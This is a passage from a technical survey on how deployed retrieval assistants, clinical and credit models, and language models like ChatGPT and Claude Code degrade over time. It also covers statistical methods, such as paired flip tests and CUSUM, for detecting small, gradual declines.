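For 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and another both times with the large one. These stable switches account for nearly all the excess changes in meaning. A few could be chance, because the model answered only twice per version. A question with two equally likely answers would produce such a switch one time in eight even if nothing had changed. Given how often repeated answers disagreed, chance alone would produce at most about 11 switches.

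Exact-match accuracy did not reflect most of the changes in answers. Ning and Li paired each answer from the small collection with one from the large collection, giving 800 pairs. In 46 pairs, only the small-collection answer matched the reference, and in 34, only the large-collection answer did, for a net loss of 12 matches. Another 155 pairs contained two different answers that both failed to match.

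A better grader would have noticed some of these changes, since exact match is strict and only about 16% of the answers passed.

The effect was smaller on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Disagreement was 5.4% between versions and 3.25% within them, an excess of about 2.1 points, while accuracy rose by 1.25 points. Five questions switched stably. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 100 of the Natural Questions, excess churn was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3.00 points. Across the tests, accuracy rose in some and fell in others, but excess churn was always positive.

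These results all come from one family of models and one way of enlarging one collection, so they don't give a general rate of churn. For Natural Questions, an average of only 1.19 of the top eight documents remained in the top eight after the expansion, yet most answers kept their meaning. The model was also slightly more accurate without documents, so it may have relied on them less than a company assistant would.

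### When churn is harmful

A changed answer may be a correction. When Ning and Li asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the TV drama *Line of Duty*, the model answered "unknown" with one shard and correctly named Polly Walker with seven. On a question about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it switched from the reference answer, the Devastator, to the Executor. Another question asked for the top three in the Grand National, a horse race, without giving a year. The model switched from the 2013 result to the 2019 one, which is a different reading of the question.

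Some updates should change the assistant's answers. If a company extends parental leave and the assistant's answer stays the same, the update has failed. A consistent switch to a new answer is more suspicious when the documents supporting the old one are still in the collection and valid, because new distractors may have pushed them out of the results.

Even a correction can cause trouble if people or software relied on the old answer. An employee who planned her leave using the assistant's figure in March needs to know that it gives a different one in May. Ning and Li leave the acceptable amount of churn to each application and recommend that people review the most consequential changes. In their test, a reviewer could start with 40 questions instead of rereading all 400.

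### Finding what a search missed

Comparing answers won't reveal a relevant document that the search has never returned. Measuring recall would, but it requires a list of the relevant documents for each query, and few companies have one. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, look for evidence of missed documents instead:

1. The assistant answers a question as usual. A language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents cover.
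2. The language model writes five further questions about relevant topics missing from the list. Each must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer, which keeps it on the subject.
3. The assistant's own search runs on these new questions.
4. The language model judges whether each new document adds a relevant topic, and puts any new topics on the list.
5. The process repeats until it finds nothing new, usually for at most three rounds.

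Each topic added in step 4 is a gap, meaning that the collection had a document about it but the first search returned none. Finding gaps this way requires no known correct answers, but it depends on the language model's judgement. To check that judgement, three people read 123 documents that Re:CAP had found but three ordinary searches had missed, even with 500 results each. They judged by majority vote that 79% of the documents added relevant information to the original answer.

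Joshi and colleagues also ran the same audit three times on 100 benchmark questions with known relevant documents. Recall, including the documents found by the extra questions, averaged 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. They therefore treat a fall of 5 points or more as a real decline. The comparison has to use the same questions, because a new sample of 100 could easily shift recall by several points. It also has to use the same language models, because upgrading one changes the baseline.

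A more serious limitation of this threshold is that calculating recall requires lists of relevant documents, which most live systems lack. Without them, an operator has two weaker signals: the number of gaps per question and the gap rate, which is the share of topics found only through the extra questions. The number of gaps per question varied by about 5% between identical audits, and a weaker search method produced only 0.28 more gaps per question than a better one, about 1.5 times the standard deviation between audits. The gap rate varied by only about 1.5%, but it was already 0.99 and 0.96 in two live systems, so it had little room to rise if retrieval got worse.

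Re:CAP is therefore more useful to these operators as a list of missed topics than as an alarm. To use the 5-point threshold, a company could label the relevant documents for a fixed set of questions and audit those questions before each change to the index. An audit requires 250 to 500 language-model calls per question and costs roughly $0.59 to $2.05 on the benchmarks, so it is better suited to periodic samples than to every request.

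Re:CAP uses the assistant's own search, so it can't find an item that has become unreachable in a graph index unless the assistant also searches by keyword. Finding those items requires a separate check of the index, such as searching for each stored item with its own vector.

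## How do decision models and language models get worse after release?

An assistant can get worse even if nobody changes its documents, and many decision systems have no document collection. A credit model, for example, uses only the details of an application, yet its errors can accumulate year after year, as Declining's do.

### Inputs, right answers and the system itself

A system's average loss at time t depends on what people send it, what the right outputs are, and what the system does:

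average loss = Σ Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y | x) × L(fₜ(x), y)

Pₜ(x) is the share of cases with input x, Pₜ(y | x) is the probability that y is the right output for that input, fₜ(x) is the system's output, and L is the loss. The sum covers every combination of x and y.

A model's error rate can rise when the mix of inputs, Pₜ(x), changes. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 5% of salaried applicants and 15% of self-employed ones. If 20% of applicants are self-employed, its error rate is 7%. If that share rises to 50%, the error rate becomes 10%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each group.

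A change in the right output for a given input, often called concept drift, alters Pₜ(y | x). In a recession, for example, people with the same income and debts default more often than before, so the old estimates of their default risk are too low.

A change in the system itself alters fₜ. A language model's provider may replace the model, edit its instructions or move it to different hardware, and the same question may then get a different answer.

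One event can change both a model's inputs and what those inputs mean. Clalit Health Services used a model that predicts the risk of hospitalisation to choose which chronic patients nurses should contact. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that a new laboratory kit, in use after March 2023, gradually shifted readings of a blood enzyme. Clalit's monitoring detected the change in inputs in mid-2023. The shift came from the kit rather than the patients, so a given reading no longer indicated the same state of health.

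Changes in inputs are the easiest to notice because operators see inputs immediately but learn outcomes later, if at all. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, identified changes in the inputs but did not quantify how developments such as new technologies changed the relation between inputs and outcomes.

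### Errors that grow with a model's age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how quickly models go out of date. They used 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and four standard types of model, which made 128 combinations. They simulated thousands of releases:

1. They picked a random date and trained a model on the preceding year of data.
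2. They measured its mean squared error on test data from the time of training.
3. They tested the same model, without retraining, on data from a random later date.
4. They divided the later error by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that the error had doubled.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. The models had all been reasonably accurate at first, and the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity they had to predict.

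Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. With some models, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between the better and worse results widened, so someone who followed only the median would have thought the model was still working well.

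Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons, even in predictions less than an hour ahead. A model whose errors follow a yearly cycle might look bad six months after training but fine at twelve. In one case, training on three months of data instead of a full year made the swings larger.

The expected error of a fixed model can't change if the inputs and their relation to the outcomes stay the same, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not entirely explain. Something in the data must have changed, even where the predicted quantity looked steady. Models differ in how much a given change increases their error. A random forest, for example, can't predict a value higher than the highest in its training data, so it will fail when a share price climbs well past last year's peak, whereas a linear model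 can extrapolate. A developer can use the same simulation on past data to choose a model that ages well.

### Clinical models in use

Those releases were simulated, but Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in real use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. System A predicted which patients would soon need intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. The table gives each measure before release, in the first six months, and after that.

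| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

AUROC again measures ranking, while the calibration slope shows whether a model's risk estimates are suitably spread out. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high estimates are too high and low ones too low. The usual formula is:

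log-odds of the actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of the estimated risk

System A's later intercept was −0.36. If that figure and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, patients the system gave an 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%. A hospital that sent a team whenever the estimate passed a fixed threshold would have sent it to the wrong number of patients.

In the first six months of A and B, AUROC fell by 0.01 and the calibration slope fell by 0.13, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have noticed little change. But D had the largest fall in AUROC and the smallest fall in slope, so calibration doesn't always worsen first.

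Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in periods when more of the model's inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. It was little related to changes in the patients' demographics. This suggests that the cause was the hospital's routines rather than its patients, but the evidence is weak because missing data and poor calibration both increased over the same months.

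Two studies that applied old models to later data also found that a model can keep ranking cases well while its probability estimates become less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model built on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had an AUROC of 0.860 on that data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. Yet its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is optimistic because it was measured on the training data, and most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. If a model overestimates every patient's chance of admission by 7 percentage points, the ranking doesn't change, but the hospital prepares seven beds too many for every 100 patients.

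*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model for predicting severe tooth loss, unchanged since 2016, on US survey data up to 2024. Its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were.

Old models can still perform well. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The best result, 0.881, came from 2013 data, so newer data isn't always better. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, which also held up in the other studies.

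### Loans and fraud

The mix of loan applicants can change a lot during a model's life. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) trained a model on 2008 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and applied it to loans from each later year up to 2018. It compared each year's risk scores with the 2008 scores using the population stability index, which is zero when the share of applicants in each score band is the same. The index rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 0.759 in 2018. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. A higher index doesn't necessarily mean the model became less accurate, because scores should change if riskier people start to apply.

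Evidence also suggests that accuracy declines, but not steadily. In *PDx* (2025), every model tested on three sets of loans got worse if nobody updated it. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025) found that models trained on 2018 loans were clearly worse at predicting defaults in 2022 than models trained on 2019 loans. The loss in accuracy was not proportional to the number of years between the training loans and the predicted ones, so a lender can't tell from a model's age alone when to replace it.

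Retraining may help less than expected. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were real fraud with the share of fraud caught, fell by 24% to 30% between the first period and the last. The original detector's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the best retrained one's from 0.30 to 0.22. Retraining raised the scores but barely changed the downward trend.

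A likely reason is that fraud in the later periods was harder to detect, or rarer. Even detectors trained on late data did worse on the late periods than on the early ones, which a detector's age can't explain. An operator who sees a score fall should therefore test a newly trained model on the same recent cases. If the new model does much better, the old one is out of date. If both do badly, the task has become harder, and retraining won't bring back the old score.

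### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A model can also appear to get worse because people act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

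Suppose a model warns about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 50 of the other 900, so the model is right in 50% of its warnings and catches 50% of the deteriorations. If staff treat everyone it warns about and prevent 30 deteriorations, the records show 20 deteriorations among the 100 patients with warnings and 70 in total. The model now seems to be right in only 20% of its warnings and to catch only 29% of the deteriorations, and more effective treatment would lower both figures further.

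A hospital that believed these figures might abandon a useful model. It might also retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would then rate patients with these symptoms as fairly safe, when they were safe because the earlier warnings had led to treatment.

In a simulation by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a model that had not changed raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points. As a result, the measured share of deteriorations caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

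Hospitals could get a fair measurement by withholding the warnings from a random group of patients, but those patients might come to harm. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the model. Let E be the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes, which is negative if the model helps. Then:

true share of correct warnings = observed share − E / (share of patients with a warning)

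In the example, the model lowered the rate from 100 to 70 per 1,000, so E is −0.03. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50, which is correct. In practice nobody observes E, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients get the treatment and how well the treatment works. Estimating how well it works requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who recovers, and no test can confirm that such data are complete. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its warnings.

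Feedback may account for some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured. Calibration fell most in systems A and B, the two that prompted staff to act. A gave the ward team a list of patients, and B sent real-time alerts. Both came to overestimate high risks, as they would if staff were preventing some of the events. But calibration was only weakly associated with how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts.

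Feedback can also hide harm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, so doctors stop treating them. The patients die, and the model's predictions look accurate, even for patients whom treatment would have saved. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this happens and finds that a model may be doing harm if its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) holds steady after release, while a fall in discrimination may mean it is helping. Hospitals therefore need to know how staff respond to a model before they can interpret a change in its discrimination.

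### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Language models after release differ from these cases in that the provider often changes the system itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
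| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions from a US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering multi-step questions through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on prime numbers, for instance, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Averages also understated how much changed. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because it corrected some old errors and made new ones.

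The code results show why the choice of measure matters. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running, although the instructions asked for code only. The code inside the marks was better than in March. Formatting also explains part of the jump on multi-step questions, because the March version had found correct answers but put them in a format that the agent's software couldn't read.

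*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper's first version had measured behaviour rather than capability. That version checked whether code ran but not whether it was correct once cleaned up, and it tested the models' ability to identify primes using only prime numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, that change would look like a collapse in ability.

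Chen and colleagues' later version, the source of the figures above, used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the drop remained. But that doesn't settle the matter, because the critics used composites with no prime factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The March version may have been good at spotting easy composites without being able to test for primes in general.

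The June version did worse than the March version because it did not follow an instruction to reason step by step. Its average response was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. The March version scored only 59.6% when it was not given that instruction.

The critics were therefore right that the results don't show a loss of underlying ability, but they accepted that this is little comfort to users. Reliability in use depends on how the model responds to the prompts it actually receives, and a company whose software runs the model's code directly would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%.

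In that experiment, developers could choose between two dated versions, but often they can't tell when a model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that the provider can point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

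Smaller changes are harder to tell from chance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure. But they ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times, and an unchanged model that succeeds on most attempts could easily produce the same result.

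### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Providers can see what changed and sometimes publish it. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models. The service that other companies' software connects to directly was unaffected.

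| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. After more complaints, the company decided it had made the wrong trade-off.

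The second change was meant to save time and money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to clear old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The model had less and less record of the reasons for its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

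The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

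The three changes affected different users on different dates. Users who never left a session idle would have missed the reasoning bug, while others might have seen the agent get worse on March 26, recover by April 10 and get worse again on April 16. Together, the complaints looked vague and inconsistent, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Such faults are also hard to see in average performance. If a bug cuts success from 80% to 60% in a tenth of sessions, overall success falls by only two percentage points.

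Anthropic's staff didn't notice the reasoning bug in their own use because many were running a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated tests. To catch it, the tests would have had to include a session left idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after it began investigating.

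The length instruction got through for a different reason: the first set of evaluations covered too few kinds of task.

Anthropic says in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the lower default effort only if "model" excludes the settings the product applies to it, which users experience together with the model.

### Faults that reached a few requests

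Anthropic had given a similar account the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers that ran its models in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
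- From August 25, a faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Also from August 25, new code exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

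Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed completely, Sonnet 4's average would have fallen by less than one point. But misrouted requests were concentrated in some conversations, because once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. For those people, failures that looked rare and random across all traffic were persistent, like Fixed's failures.

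Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. These evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can complete a task even when its intermediate work is worse. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

User complaints were the earliest signal in both years, but they are hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison considered the August episode notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Here, Anthropic confirmed that Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests for 56.5 hours.

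### Decline within a single conversation

A language model can also get worse over a few minutes, with no update and no change in the outside world. Each reply, including any mistakes in it, becomes part of the model's input for the next one.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, first tested models on 48 arithmetic problems that a user revealed piece by piece. Each model answered both with its earlier replies in view and with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop could be due to chance.

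A second experiment used conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything so far. A program kept the correct totals and checked every answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth.

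Accuracy over the last 80 turns was 10% to 14% even in conversations that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't fully explain the decline. Accuracy was 82% to 86% when the models received a correct summary of the current totals instead of the whole conversation. The summary shortened the text, removed the model's old replies and supplied the right totals all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

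Şenol then checked whether an operator without the correct answers could have noticed the decline. For GPT-4o-mini, the study drew three replies at every turn and computed several measures of their quality:

| GPT-4o-mini | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of the reasoning in repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
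| Agreement between final answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The replies grew more alike as they became less accurate. A model with the wrong stock level for a warehouse, for example, can reason from that figure to the same wrong answer every time. Agreement between final answers fell overall, but slowly, and mostly after the replies had lost their accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary, like Random's, but these errors had become more consistent, like Fixed's.

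Automatic alarms on these measures didn't warn reliably either. An alarm needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison, and here there was none because the decline began with the first turn. A single conversation also contains little data. In simulations, 100 turns were enough to reliably detect a fall in accuracy of about 50 points, but not a fall of 10 to 30 points. Combining 18 conversations made a fall of about 10 points detectable.

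The models in these experiments are small and well behind the current best. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, was left out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so stronger models may stay accurate for longer. The tasks were also unusually sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong total can affect every answer that depends on it. For such tasks, Şenol recommends keeping the totals in a separate, verified record and sending it with each request. By the hundredth turn, this also cut the model's input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

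## How can a small, gradual decline be detected?

Suppose a company releases each new version of its assistant if it is no more than 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the version in use. If each of the next twenty versions loses 0.4 points, all twenty will pass, and the assistant will end up 8 points less accurate. Declining lost 5 points in a year, or about 0.4 a month, so it could have passed this check at every monthly release.

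### A reference that stays the same

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic program. The updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity (the share of healthy people the program correctly clears). Each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, so every two updates left both 1.25 points lower. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version, and tolerated drops of up to 5 points, consistently let both measures decline.

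Some developers let a new version of a system replace the current one even if it is slightly worse. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a program that predicts how fast language models will run on different computers. A retrained version replaces the current one if its error is at most 0.5 percentage points higher. In the one update cycle described, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, and the new version went into use. The dataset had also grown, so the program may not have become worse, but the rule would allow the same rise again at the next update.

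A system can decline gradually even if every check on its updates is correct. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents a test that limits the chance of ever giving a false verdict, however many updates a company makes. But a "safe" verdict means only that an update lost less than the tolerance compared with the previous version. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, twenty updates could each be correctly judged safe and together lose almost 10 points.

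The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the first approved version. The first version to lose 0.4 points would still pass, but the second would be 0.8 points below the reference and would fail.

A reference can also become too easy to beat. If the assistant improves from 80% to 90%, a rule that compares updates only with the first version would let it fall back to 79.5%. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where updates went through periods of improvement and decline, comparing only with the first version worked about as badly as approving every update. They recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. A simpler approximation is to compare it with two versions, the original and the best since.

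Removing the tolerance wouldn't solve the problem on a small test, because a worse version can score higher by luck. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small language-model agents revised their own instructions and kept any revision that raised their score on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

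### Counting losses and gains

A fixed reference is useful only if the company can measure small differences from it. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, developed at Amazon to test whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate.

Both versions answer the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference in accuracy, so only the flips carry information. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, out of N questions, then:

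fall in accuracy = (b − c) / N

If accuracy hasn't changed, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The tester can therefore treat the flips as coin tosses and calculate how likely a fair coin is to produce such an uneven split.

Suppose the company asks 10,000 questions, 10% of them flip, and accuracy falls by 1 point. That means 550 losses and 450 gains. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives 550 or more heads less than once in a thousand attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

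fall × √(N / flip rate) = 0.01 × √(10,000 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2

At the 5% level, the tester reports a decline when the measured ratio is above 1.64. The measured ratio varies randomly around the true one, so the tester will report a decline about 94% of the time when the true ratio is 3.2.

A fall of 0.3 points is much harder to detect. With the same 10,000 questions, the ratio is 0.95, and the tester would detect the decline only 24% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the true ratio has to be about 2.49, which requires:

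N = 0.1 × (2.49 / 0.003)² ≈ 69,000 questions

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracy scores as independent, as if each version had answered a different set of questions. With accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, this makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. In the example with 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.71 points instead of 0.32, and the 1-point fall would no longer be statistically significant.

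Pairing helps most when a system gives consistent results. If Fixed hadn't changed, it would have no flips, so even a few losses would stand out. Random would flip on 18% of questions between two identical runs, and pairing gives it no advantage over independent samples.

### Small falls after compression

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to quantised models, which store or process numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They ran most of the models on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One change reduced the precision of Llama-3.1 8B's attention calculations and of the intermediate results stored while generating text. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from 42.4% to 41.7%, with a p-value of 1.69e-05. If the change had not affected accuracy, a split this uneven would occur about once in 59,000 tests.

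The published rates imply about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. The fall was more than four standard errors when the scores were paired, but would have been less than two if they had been treated as independent. Accuracy rose slightly on one of the six benchmarks, so someone comparing the scores by eye might have dismissed the decline.

The number of flips alone is a poor indicator of declining accuracy. Another quantised version of the same model had nearly as many flips, 8.7% compared with 9.0%, but no measurable loss of accuracy. Rounding errors also caused flips in the unmodified model, 1.3% when it was rerun with the same command and up to 2.8% when the hardware or software running it was changed.

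The method also flagged a fall of 0.29 points in a larger Llama model. Only 4.2% of that model's answers flipped, which made a small fall easier to see. But the evidence is weaker than in the first case. The p-value was 0.025, and the researchers tested many versions in three ways each, so they would expect a few results like this by chance.

Kübler and colleagues suggest shrinking the test by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and its result never varied on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by quantisation. This makes sense for comparing many compressed copies of one model, but it is risky for long-term monitoring. If the assistant answers every question about parental leave correctly today, the company would remove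 those questions and could miss a new fault in that topic.

### Adding up weekly evidence

A company that watches for slow decline runs many paired tests, and each one can raise a false alarm. If it runs a new test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if the assistant hasn't changed. Adding each week's results to the old ones and testing the total again also raises the false alarm rate, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*.

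A different approach is to set the alarm on evidence accumulated over time. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule from factory quality control:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the measured fall below the reference in week t, and k is an allowance, usually half the fall that the company wants to detect. The running total S starts at zero and never goes below it. The company investigates when S reaches a threshold h.

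Suppose both versions answer 4,000 requests a week and 10% of the results flip. The standard error of the weekly measurement is then 0.5 points. With k = 0.25 and h = 2, nine weeks might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fall (points) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 2.15 |

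The alarm comes in week 9. No single week's result would have triggered an alarm, because a fall must exceed 0.82 points to be significant on its own.

The choice of h is a trade between false alarms and delay, the two quantities that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring a language model. A standard approximation gives these averages for the example:

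| Threshold h | Time between false alarms if nothing changes | Delay in detecting a lasting fall of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 2 points | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 2.5 points | 18 years | 10 weeks |

These figures assume that the errors in different weeks are independent, so the company needs new requests every week. If it reuses the same questions and the reference version's stored answers, an unlucky set of questions or stored answers that happened to be unusually good will push every week's result in the same direction, and the total may climb even though nothing has changed.

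### Tests that allow constant checking

Some tests, such as the one in *PACE*, remain valid however often someone looks at the results. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, to detect a decline, bets a fraction of it on each flip being a loss. With a fraction of 0.1, each loss multiplies the stake by 1.1 and each gain by 0.9. The tester reports a decline if the stake reaches 20.

If losses and gains are equally likely, the bet is fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The tester can therefore check after every flip and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole test is still at most 5%.

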